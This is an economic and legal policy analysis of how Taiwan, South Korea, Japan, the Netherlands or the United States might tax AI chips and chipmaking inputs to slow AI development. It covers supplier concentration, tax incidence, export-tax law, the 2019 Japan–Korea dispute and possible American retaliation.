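Taiwanese factories make most of the best AI chips, so a Taiwanese tax on manufacture, unlike an American import tax, would apply to chips bound for data centres in Texas, Finland and Malaysia alike. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply other things chipmakers need, and could tax those too, wherever the finished chips end up.

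Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. By comparison, the goods on one international control list for nuclear exports each have between 6 and 59.

### Who supplies each stage

ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, shipped its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers only began using the machines for mass production in about 2019. A competitor starting today would probably need at least a decade. But a chipmaker that already owns these machines can keep using them for years, and a tax on new ones would cost it nothing until it expanded.

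TSMC had a record 72.5 per cent of the foundry market (the business of making chips that other companies design) in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung had 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC 5.4 per cent (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026). These shares include simple chips for cars and appliances, and TSMC's share of advanced AI chips is higher. Nvidia designs each chip for a particular TSMC process, so it would have to redesign the chip before Samsung or Intel could make it.

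Buyers can change suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) faster. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* puts SK Hynix at 50 per cent of HBM revenue in the second quarter, Samsung at 33 and the American company Micron at 18 (rounded). Samsung had gained 12 percentage points in three months. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that SK Hynix was late with its newest memory, HBM4, because customers had not yet approved it. So a buyer can move its orders within a few months, but only to a supplier whose memory it has already approved.

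Japanese companies make roughly 90% of the most advanced photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography. They also make about half of the world's silicon wafers, and Tokyo Electron sells most of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Closest alternatives | Rough time to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML | None | A decade or more |
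| Fabrication | TSMC | Samsung, Intel | Two to three years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | ASE, Amkor, Intel | One to two years |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung | Micron | Six months to a year |
| Advanced photoresists | Japanese companies | American and South Korean companies | One to two years |

These switching times are estimates that assume the alternative supplier has spare capacity. Few suppliers do in 2026, so switching would often take longer.

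### How much a charge on one component adds

Suppose an AI chip sells for $40,000 and contains $5,000 of high-bandwidth memory. A 25 per cent charge on the memory comes to $1,250, or 3.1 per cent of the price of the chip. The charge is smaller still at other stages. A lithography machine that costs $200 million and makes ten million exposures over its lifetime costs $20 per exposure. If a wafer needs 20 exposures and yields 30 chips, each chip accounts for about $13 of the machine's price, and a 25 per cent charge on the machine adds about $3 per chip.

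| What the government taxes | Cost per chip | A 25% charge adds | Rise in chip price | Rate needed to add 25% to the chip's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $5,000 | $1,250 | 3.1% | 200% |
| Fabrication and packaging | $3,000 | $750 | 1.9% | 333% |
| Japanese chemicals and silicon | $20 | $5 | 0.01% | 50,000% |
| Lithography machines | $13 | $3 | 0.01% | 75,000% |

(The costs are illustrative. They fit Nvidia's gross margin, which implies that a $40,000 chip costs about $10,000 to produce.)

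The Netherlands could stop advanced chip production within a few years by refusing to let ASML sell or service its machines, but it could hardly slow AI by taxing the machines. At the rate in the last row, the tax on a single machine would be $150 billion. No chipmaker would pay that, so the tax would effectively ban new machines, including those that make processors for phones.

A tax on memory or fabrication is more practical. With a demand elasticity of 1.3, a 3.1 per cent rise in price would lead companies to buy about 4 per cent fewer chips. If compute doubles every six months, the delay would be about eleven days. Nvidia could magnify the effect by adding its usual markup to the tax. Keeping a gross margin of 75 per cent would require raising the price by $5,000, which would reduce purchases by about 14 per cent. During a shortage, though, Nvidia can already charge as much as buyers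 will pay, so it would have little room to pass on higher costs.

The memory makers could also absorb the charge. SK Hynix had an operating margin of 80 per cent in the third quarter, according to Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*. If that margin applied to HBM, the memory in the example would cost $1,000 to make. SK Hynix could cut its price to $4,000, leave the buyer's total at $5,000 and still make $3,000. Its contracts might force it to absorb some of the charge. It has long-term agreements with 14 major customers. Such agreements cap prices for about half of all purchases of DRAM, the type of memory from which HBM is built, according to 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. TSMC could absorb a charge too, though its operating margin is lower, at 58.7 per cent (박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*).

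To make the tax reach buyers, a government could charge a fixed $1,250 on each stack of HBM, which would add the full $10,000 to a chip with eight stacks. But a high charge in South Korea alone would shift orders to Micron, which makes its HBM elsewhere. The earlier formula for a tax on manufacture gave low leakage because it was applied to a tax on the whole chip. Memory is only an eighth of the chip's price in this example, so when memory prices rise by 1 per cent, companies buy only about 0.16 per cent fewer chips. With that elasticity, and with Micron as the untaxed 18 per cent of the market, the formula gives leakage of 18 per cent at a supply elasticity of 0.2 and 53 per cent at 1.

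Taiwan faces a slower version of the same problem. In July, TSMC raised its planned investment in the United States by $100 billion, to $265 billion, according to *Taiwan backs TSMC's US expansion while reaffirming advanced chip leadership at home* (Chuang, 2026). A Taiwanese tax on manufacture would give TSMC another reason to build in Arizona. The Taiwanese government wants the opposite and has promised to keep the company's best processes at home, according to *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

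### Which Chinese chips would escape

A tax in Taiwan or South Korea would not apply to the chips that Huawei builds from Chinese processors and memory, but Huawei makes too few of them for this to matter much before 2028.

Dutch and Japanese taxes would reach further into China, because SMIC uses older ASML machines and Japanese chemicals, but the charge per chip would still be tiny. A Taiwanese tax would also apply to the Nvidia chips that Chinese labs buy or rent, although scarcity already keeps prices in China so high that importers might bear most of the tax. A Taiwanese tax would therefore shrink the American lead less than an American import tax at the same effective rate, as long as Chinese labs still depended on Nvidia.

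### Could these governments legally tax exports?

World trade rules forbid most limits on export quantities but generally allow export taxes. A country normally has to charge the same rate for every destination, which suits a tax meant for every buyer but makes it hard to exempt a powerful ally.

**Taiwan** already charges exporters a trade promotion fee of 0.04 per cent of the value of their goods. If the legislature passed a larger charge on AI chips, the customs service could collect it in the same way. Customs officers would have to identify the chips by performance, as American officers now do.

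**South Korea**'s trade agreement with the United States bars it from taxing exports to America unless it also taxes the same goods sold at home. It could comply by taxing all HBM as it leaves the factory. Officials would have good data for this, since Korean export statistics already show HBM shipments by region. The investment firm Bernstein used these statistics to estimate third-quarter sales of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, according to 권.

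**Japan** would need a new law to introduce an export tax. Its trade ministry can restrict exports through licensing without one.

**The Netherlands** has the least freedom because the European Union sets its trade policy, including duties on exports to countries outside the EU. The Dutch government can require export licences on security grounds, as it has for some ASML machines since 2023, but an export duty would need a proposal from the European Commission and the support of enough other EU governments. The Netherlands could try a domestic tax on every lithography machine made in the country, but since ASML exports nearly all of them, opponents could argue in court that the tax was in effect an export duty.

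### Would a tax be in their interest?

A country that dominates a market can gain by taxing its exports, because foreign buyers pay part of the tax. Taiwan is unusually well placed to do this. TSMC charges Nvidia far less than Nvidia's customers would pay, and Nvidia keeps the difference. A Taiwanese tax could move some of that profit to Taiwan's government. TSMC can also take more of the profit by raising prices, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that the company is using its bargaining power more openly. Either way, Nvidia could lose billions of dollars without selling fewer chips.

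A tax large enough to slow AI is much less attractive to the supplier country, which would lose sales, jobs and tax revenue while sharing any gain in safety with every other country. Park (2026) reports in *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027* that South Korea expects 216.7 trillion won (about $160 billion) in corporate tax in 2027, and attributes the surge largely to Samsung and SK Hynix. Based on Bernstein's estimates, if sales held up, a 25 per cent charge on HBM would raise about $16 billion a year, a tenth of the expected corporate tax. If the charge made companies order much less memory, South Korea would lose some of that corporate tax.

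South Koreans have nevertheless argued all year about who should benefit from the chip boom. President Lee Jae Myung and other policymakers suggested a national or even international debate on excess corporate gains (Jung, 2026, *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?*). *Chipmakers face pressure to share ‘excess profits’ despite investment pledge* (Nam, 2026) describes proposals for a national wealth fund, public shareholdings in companies, higher corporate taxes on the largest firms and payments to rural areas. Oh Jun-ho, a former leader of the Basic Income Party, wanted to put 100 trillion won a year into a fund that would pay every citizen more than 600,000 won after 30 years. An industry official answered that sharing profits as well as tax revenue would weaken the incentive to invest.

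The government has chosen the milder option so far. *Government eyes new fund to invest tax windfall from AI-driven chip boom* (Yi, 2026) reports a plan to invest the extra revenue from existing taxes. None of these proposals would charge for each chip, and most would not change the price of memory. A tax on profits could slow AI only if it led Samsung and SK Hynix to build fewer plants.

Taiwan's debate over sharing the wealth from AI is about inequality. Two-thirds of salaried workers earn less than the average wage while profits at electronics companies soar (Chuang 2026, *Lawmakers debate wealth-sharing policies as AI-related gains push Taiwan toward K-shaped economy*). In June, legislators asked the finance ministry to consider a tax on the rich. Taiwan has also begun to collect a carbon fee, and chip companies pay the most. The first payments, from 240 companies in all industries, came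 to $156 million (Liu 2026, *Taiwan starts collecting carbon fee, with highest amount from semiconductor firms*). TSMC's revenue in one quarter is about 300 times that amount.

In Japan and the Netherlands, the main question has been how much public money to spend on the chip industry. The Dutch government announced €2.5 billion for the region around ASML in 2024, after the company hinted that it might expand abroad.

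### What happened when Japan acted alone

In July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of photoresists, hydrogen fluoride (used to etch and clean chips) and fluorinated polyimide (used in displays). Approval could take 90 days. Japan said South Korea's export controls were too lax, but South Koreans saw the measure as punishment for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War. In August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners.

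Samsung and SK Hynix drew on their stocks, looked for other suppliers and tested Korean hydrogen fluoride. The South Korean government paid for research into domestic substitutes and complained to the World Trade Organization. It also removed Japan from its own list of trusted partners and came close to ending an agreement to share military intelligence. South Korean consumers boycotted Japanese beer and clothes, as well as holidays in Japan.

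Japan approved enough shipments to keep the Korean chip plants running. But its exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell by almost 90% between 2018 and 2022, as Korean companies learned to make it pure enough. Japanese photoresists were harder to replace. Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist imports fell from more than 90% to about 75%, partly because South Korea bought photoresist made in Belgium by a Japanese-owned venture. Japan lifted the special controls in March 2023, and South Korea withdrew its complaint.

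A 25 per cent tax would have given South Korean companies much less reason to switch suppliers. They feared that a missing chemical would shut plants worth billions of dollars, whereas paying a quarter more for it would have added a few dollars to the cost of a chip. A tax on HBM or fabrication high enough to slow AI would give buyers a stronger reason to switch, closer to the one Japan's restrictions created, because they could save thousands of dollars per chip. They would probably start with the parts that are easiest to replace and keep their new suppliers after the tax ended. South Korea also retaliated in areas unrelated to chips, and the United States could do the same on a far larger scale.

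### How the United States might retaliate

The nearest precedent is the digital services tax, which many countries charge on the revenue of large internet companies, most of them American. On 26 June 2026 President Trump threatened an immediate 100 per cent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes one, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals (Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026)). The European Union, which had ratified its trade deal with the United States the day before, refused to give way (Stan's *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (2026)). In July Trump announced an investigation of the EU's treatment of American technology companies (CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

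Trump would find it hard to impose such a tariff overnight. The Supreme Court struck down his country-by-country tariffs in February. The law he turned to next limits tariffs to 15 per cent and 150 days, and Section 301 tariffs require an investigation first. More than a dozen countries have adopted digital services taxes despite years of American threats. But Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Canada had far more to lose than the EU because it sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States.

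Taiwan sent about 30% of its exports to the United States in 2025, and South Korea about a sixth. Both also rely on the United States for their defence. Taiwan buys most of its weapons there and hopes for American help if China attacks, and American troops are stationed in South Korea. South Korea would be risking trade worth roughly $120 billion a year for perhaps $16 billion from a tax on HBM. The Netherlands would have the EU's trade power behind it if the tax were EU-wide, but it too relies on the United States for defence, through NATO.

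American officials would probably object to a Taiwanese chip tax more than to a digital services tax like France's, because it would apply to equipment for data centres in Texas and not just to what internet companies earn from French users. The United States has threatened Taiwan's chip industry over much smaller grievances. In September 2026 Trump complained again that chipmaking had moved to Taiwan and threatened a heavy tariff, 200 per cent according to the headline of 三立新聞網's *快訊／川普又要課台晶片200%關稅 龔明鑫說話了*. Taiwan's economy minister replied by pointing to the duty-free allowance agreed in January.

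If the United States answered a Taiwanese chip tax with a tariff on Taiwanese AI chips, American data centres would pay both. The tariff could slow American AI more than the original tax did. Trump would therefore have reason to exempt the chips and retaliate with tariffs on other goods, such as machine tools, or with delays to arms sales. Taiwan could threaten to withhold chips in return, but the United States is the country whose help it would need most in a war.

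Irwin and colleagues suggest that smaller countries protect themselves by introducing AI taxes together, and note that the EU passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. If Taiwan, South Korea and Japan taxed AI chips and HBM at the same time, buyers would have fewer alternative suppliers, and a tariff on all three countries would cost American consumers more than a tariff on one. The three would still have to agree on how to divide the revenue, and Japan and South Korea had a serious dispute in 2019 over three chemicals. Their factories would also still need American design software and machines.

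## Could the United States make its tax apply to chips sold anywhere?

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, but when TSMC ships them directly from Taiwan to a buyer in Finland, neither an American import tax nor a tax on sales inside the United States applies. The US government could still try to tax the sale on the grounds that the designer is American, the seller needs an American export licence, or the Taiwanese factory uses American technology. It could also require the chips to pass through an American port.

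Even a tax on every buyer in the world would slow AI only a little more than an import tax does. In the two-region model, if compute doubles every six months, a worldwide 25 per cent tax delays everyone by ten days to a month, compared with one to four weeks for the import tax. American companies would keep more chips than under an import tax, because foreign buyers would no longer pay less than American ones. The advantage of a worldwide tax is that an American lab could not avoid it by building in Finland.

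### The ban on taxing exports

The Export Clause of the US Constitution bans taxes on exports: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The historian Joseph Thorndike writes in Tax Notes' *The Nvidia Deal and Taxing Exports* that the Southern states, which did most of the exporting, feared Congress might tax their crops as an indirect attack on slavery. The drafters considered banning taxes on only some goods, but chose a complete ban to reassure those states.

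The leading case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. International Business Machines Corp* (1996). Congress may tax goods before their export begins if it taxes similar goods for the home market in the same way. Once export begins, Congress may not tax them, even if it taxes domestic goods at the same rate. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp* (1998), the Court confirmed one exception for user fees, which must roughly match the cost of a government service the exporter receives.

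| Case | Charge | Ruling on exports |
|---|---|---|
| *Pace v. Burgess* (1876) | 25-cent stamp on each package of tobacco for export | Allowed as payment for a stamp that prevented fraud |
| *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904) | Excise on filled cheese made under an export contract | Allowed, since all filled cheese bore it before export |
| *Thames & Mersey* (1915) | Stamp tax on marine insurance | Barred, since exporters need insurance |
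| *Peck v. Lowe* (1918) | Income tax on an exporting company | Allowed as a general tax on net income |
| *Spalding v. Edwards* (1923) | Tax on the sale of baseball equipment | Barred, since the sale took place as export began |
| *IBM* (1996) | Tax on premiums paid to foreign insurers | Barred, although it did not single out exports |
| *U.S. Shoe* (1998) | Harbour charge of 0.125 per cent of a cargo's value | Barred, since value is a poor measure of harbour use |

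Lower courts have followed these rulings closely. In 2022, an appeals court struck down a federal tax on exported crude oil after the trading company Trafigura challenged it. According to Morgan Lewis' *Successful Oil Excise Tax Challenge Leads to Opportunities and Uncertainty for Exporters* (2022), the court first asked whether the charge depended on the quantity or value of the goods. By that test, a fixed tax of $10,000 on each exported chip would be as vulnerable as a tax of 25 per cent of its price. A fee that covered only the cost of inspecting a chip could be lawful, but it would be too small to affect how many chips anyone bought.

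A chip shipped from Taiwan to Finland, however, has never been in an American state. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, notes that some cases limit the clause to goods leaving American soil, but that the Supreme Court has not settled the point. If the courts adopted that limit, Congress could tax foreign sales of chips made in Taiwan but not exports of the same chips made in Arizona.

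### An excise on worldwide sales

Congress could tax American designers on every AI chip they sell, wherever it is made or sold. At a rate of 25 per cent, Nvidia would owe $10,000 on a $40,000 chip shipped from Taiwan, whether it went to Finland or Texas. Few companies would have to file returns. The simplest way to avoid the tax would be to sell through a foreign subsidiary, but Congress could include those sales. It already taxes American companies on much of what their foreign subsidiaries earn.

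Chips made in Arizona need separate treatment, because a tax on their sale abroad would conflict with *Spalding*. Under *Cornell*, Congress could instead tax them as they leave the production line, whoever the buyer is. The law would also have to treat a company's use of its own chips as a sale, since Google and Amazon install many of the chips they design in their own data centres.

A surtax on the designers' profits would be safer in court because of *Peck*. But like any tax on monopoly profits, it would raise money without giving Nvidia a reason to sell fewer chips.

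### A fee for an export licence

The 15 per cent deal on Nvidia's H20 sales to China made payment a condition of the export licences. To apply this worldwide, the Commerce Department would have to require a licence for every destination and charge for each one.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids any fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. In Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025), Kendler, a former export-control official, calls the authority for the 15 per cent deal "murky", even if the deal is a side agreement outside the licensing process. Dong objects on constitutional grounds that a charge that raises revenue, instead of covering an agency's costs, is a tax, which only Congress can impose. Congress could repeal the ban on fees and authorise the charge itself, but the Export Clause would still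 bar the charge on chips exported from American soil.

The China charges have faced little challenge, partly because the companies that pay them prefer them to a ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that if Nvidia won a lawsuit, the government could refuse the licences. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked only for company records. Dong argues that many others could sue, including rival chipmakers, customers whose orders are delayed, and California, which taxes part of Nvidia's profit. The Congressional Research Service is less sure that anyone has the legal right to sue.

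A worldwide fee would give Nvidia a much better reason to go to court, because the company would have to pay on sales to Finland that it can now make without a fee. The government would also find it harder to threaten to deny Nvidia licences, because denying them for most of Europe, as it already does for China, would start a quarrel with allies.

### Sending chips through an American port

Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that H200s bound for China have to pass through the United States, where they incur the 25 per cent tariff.

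The same detour could work for other destinations. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips this year, and if 28 per cent go to buyers outside the United States, about 1.7 million would have to make the detour. A tariff of $10,000 per chip would raise about $17 billion. Customs could probably handle the volume, though many chips leave the assembly plant in racks that weigh more than a tonne.

It is unclear whether the existing tariff is legal. Section 232 allows tariffs that "adjust the imports" of a product, but critics cited by the Congressional Research Service say the administration is instead adjusting imports in order to impose a tariff. Defenders reply that the tariff could apply to some chips for domestic use, and that Nvidia could avoid it by manufacturing in America the chips it sells to China, which is the kind of result Section 232 is meant to encourage.

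Both sides make similar points about the Export Clause. The government collects the tariff when chips arrive, not when they leave, and would not charge it on a chip made in Arizona for China. But nearly all the chips it taxes are on their way to China, and they would not enter the country without the testing rule. Dong compares the tariff to the insurance tax in *Thames & Mersey* and considers it more vulnerable to challenge than the 15 per cent fee, since the H20s covered by that fee could go directly from Taiwan to China. Routing chips through the United States therefore weakens the government's position under the Constitution, although it helps the government avoid the ban on licence fees.

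The government's most useful precedent is a 2008 appeals court decision by Judge Rader, *Nufarm America's, Inc. v. United States*. Nufarm had brought goods into the United States, processed them, and exported the product to Canada. The court allowed the government to keep the import duty. But Nufarm chose to do its processing in the United States, whereas H200s enter the country only because the government requires it.

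A tariff meant to slow AI would be easier to defend than the present one. It would not exempt American data centres, so most of the revenue would come from chips that stay in the country. The government could describe it as an ordinary import duty with no refund for re-exported goods. But it would still not apply to the chips bound for Finland unless the Commerce Department required Nvidia to ship them through the United States.

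### Charging for chips made with American technology

The foreign direct product rule already puts Nvidia chips made in Taiwan under US export law, and it could also cover chips that no American company designed. It can apply whenever the maker used certain American software or a plant that depends on American equipment, as TSMC's plants do. The Commerce Department can therefore require a licence when a Taiwanese factory makes an AI chip for a French designer, even if the buyer is Finnish.

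The United States used the rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC, and extended it in October 2022 to advanced chips for China. It has never used the rule to collect money. The ban on licence fees applies here too, so Congress would have to authorise the payment. The Export Clause is less of an obstacle, since the chip need not pass through an American state, but the United States would be claiming much more authority over other countries' business, because it would be taxing sales between foreign parties.

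The table shows which chips each method could reach if Congress authorised it, taking a buyer in Finland as the example.

| Chip | Excise on American designers | Tariff after a forced detour | Payment under the foreign direct product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chip made in Taiwan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia chip made in Arizona | Only if taxed at the factory | No, because it is not an import | No, because of the Export Clause |
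| French chip made in Taiwan | No | Yes, if it needs an American licence | Yes |
| Huawei chip made in China | No | No | Only on paper |

### Objections under trade law

World trade rules are stricter about licence fees than about export taxes. A government may charge a fee for handling an export only up to the approximate cost of the service, which rules out a fee of 25 per cent. A worldwide licensing system might also conflict with the ban on limiting export quantities.

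Taxing chips on this detour may conflict with trade agreements. Countries have agreed not to charge customs duties on goods that are only passing through, though the US government could argue that chips sent for laboratory testing are doing more than that. In 1996 the United States also agreed to charge no tariffs on semiconductors and computers from other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO).

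The United States would probably invoke the national security exception in WTO rules. A WTO panel rejected that defence of its steel tariffs in December 2022, and the United States kept them. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019, so a country that loses can block the ruling by appealing. The practical risk is therefore retaliation by the countries whose buyers pay the tax.

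### What foreign buyers have had to accept

The United States has gone further in setting conditions on chip sales abroad than in charging for them. The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, would have set terms for chip sales to nearly every country. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes three groups of countries: eighteen allies that could buy freely, countries under an arms embargo that could buy nothing, and all others, which could each import about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027. Companies that met strict security conditions could get more than this limit, which is a twentieth of the capacity of OpenAI's Abilene site.

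The framework also limited relocation. To get a general permit to build abroad, an American company had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, says in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that permit holders would have had to account for their chips regularly and admit American inspectors.

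Combined with a chip import tax, these rules would have kept most displaced chips out of Malaysia and India, but not out of Finland or Canada. They could also have reduced the total number of chips worldwide. In the same discussion, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis argues that Nvidia could not redirect all the blocked chips to the West, because the West was short of data centres.

The Trump administration dropped the framework before buyers had to comply, so nobody knows how they would have responded. CSIS expected some of the middle group to build less advanced AI systems of their own to reduce their dependence on Washington, and to turn to open-source models, many of them Chinese.

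A year later the Commerce Department drafted a replacement. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), companies would have needed American permission for almost every export of AI chips, even to allies. Capital Brief's *US drafts rules requiring American approval for all AI chip exports worldwide* reports that orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have needed only a simple review. If one company wanted more than 200,000 in a single country, that country's government would have had to make security commitments and matching investments in American AI. The Reuters reporter Freifeld writes that the department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026, and that a former official blamed disagreement within the administration.

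Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had already agreed to invest in the United States as part of deals for American chips, so some foreign governments will evidently pay for access. But those investments help to build American data centres, so they are more likely to speed up American AI than to slow it. Foreign buyers who paid a tax would get nothing in return except slower progress at the frontier of AI, which they may not want.

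### A tax at home and an export ban abroad

Instead of charging foreign buyers, Congress could tax chips in the United States and forbid exports to any country that does not tax them at a similar rate. Finland would then have to choose between adopting a 25 per cent tax and going without Nvidia's chips. If it adopted the tax, it would keep the revenue.

This avoids the Export Clause, which forbids taxes on exports but lets Congress restrict them. Congress has considered taking a larger part in such decisions through a bill, H.R. 6875. The Congressional Research Service says it would bar the government from licensing exports of certain chips to China and other "countries of concern" without congressional approval. The bill would restrict exports but not American purchases, so it covers only half of the combination.

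An export ban is a less believable threat than an export tax because it is cruder. If the German government refused to tax chips, the United States would have to stop Nvidia's sales in Germany and cut off American cloud companies that had already started building there. A ban would also be harder than an export tax to reconcile with trade rules. And Germany could adopt the tax but return the money to its data centres as a subsidy.

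### What would undo a worldwide tax

At $10,000 a chip, the tax on Nvidia's output this year would be about $59 billion. A tax that large would give any American designer a reason to move its legal home abroad. Existing law makes that hard for an established company, but a new company could start abroad, and an American one could let a foreign partner design and sell its next chip. An excise on American designers would therefore cover a shrinking share of chips over several years, as new designs replaced old ones. The foreign direct product rule would cover many of those foreign designs, as long as their makers still needed American tools.

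Chinese chips are harder for the United States to tax. If a worldwide tax raised the price of Nvidia's B300 from $40,000 to $50,000, its advantage over Huawei's Ascend 950DT in arithmetic per dollar would shrink from 3.4 times to 2.7 times, and the Ascend would provide a quarter more memory bandwidth per dollar than the B300. Huawei has few chips to export now, but it could have many more by 2030. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned companies everywhere that using some Ascend chips risked breaking American export law, but that might not deter a buyer who wanted to avoid an American tax.

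Every option except the excise also depends on allies. Belfield notes that the existing export controls need the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which share American concerns about China and value their alliances with Washington. Those reasons to cooperate don't apply to a tax on their own data centres. Taiwan could order TSMC not to collect it. The United States could respond by withholding software and spare parts from TSMC, but American AI companies would be among the first to suffer. A 1996 European Union law forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions, and the EU could extend that law to the tax.

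### A joint tax by the supplier countries

Belfield proposes an agreement in which supplier countries would sell advanced AI chips only to states with approved AI safety rules. It would need only five members: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield argues that these countries would not tolerate a "compute haven", a state that attracted AI developers by leaving them unregulated, and sees no reason for them to supply one with chips. A state they cut off could not rely on a stockpile for long, because chips go out of date quickly.

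Belfield's argument about havens is weaker for a tax than for safety rules. The main reason it gives for suppliers to refuse a haven is that dangerous AI built there could harm them too, but an untaxed data centre is no more dangerous than a taxed one of the same size. The other reason, that suppliers would resent competitors who undercut them, does apply to a tax. However, governments put up with ordinary tax havens for decades, and critics have long accused the Netherlands, which supplies chipmaking equipment, of helping companies avoid tax.

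A joint tax at the factory would not require anyone to refuse sales to a haven, because the buyer would pay before the chip was shipped. It would also avoid the American constitutional problem, since Taiwan has no equivalent of the Export Clause and could charge $10,000 on every advanced AI chip that TSMC finished, including those for Finland. The United States and South Korea would tax the chips made in their own factories, and *Cornell* permits the American tax. Japan and the Netherlands would have little to collect, but they could refuse to equip chip factories in any country that did not join the tax.

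The members could keep records without a large bureaucracy. Belfield suggests that a register of advanced chips could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. These chips make up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips, by an estimate Belfield cites, so the tax would not apply to phones and cars.

The members would find it harder to agree on who gets the money. If Taiwan collected $10,000 on each of Nvidia's chips and kept it, about $42 billion a year would come from chips bound for the United States, and Congress would be unlikely to accept that. Taiwan could instead send each importing country the tax on its own chips, minus a small share for collection. Finland would gain revenue, which would make it less likely to object. But any of these governments could refund the tax through subsidies, and the others would find those much harder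 to detect than untaxed chips leaving a factory in Taiwan.
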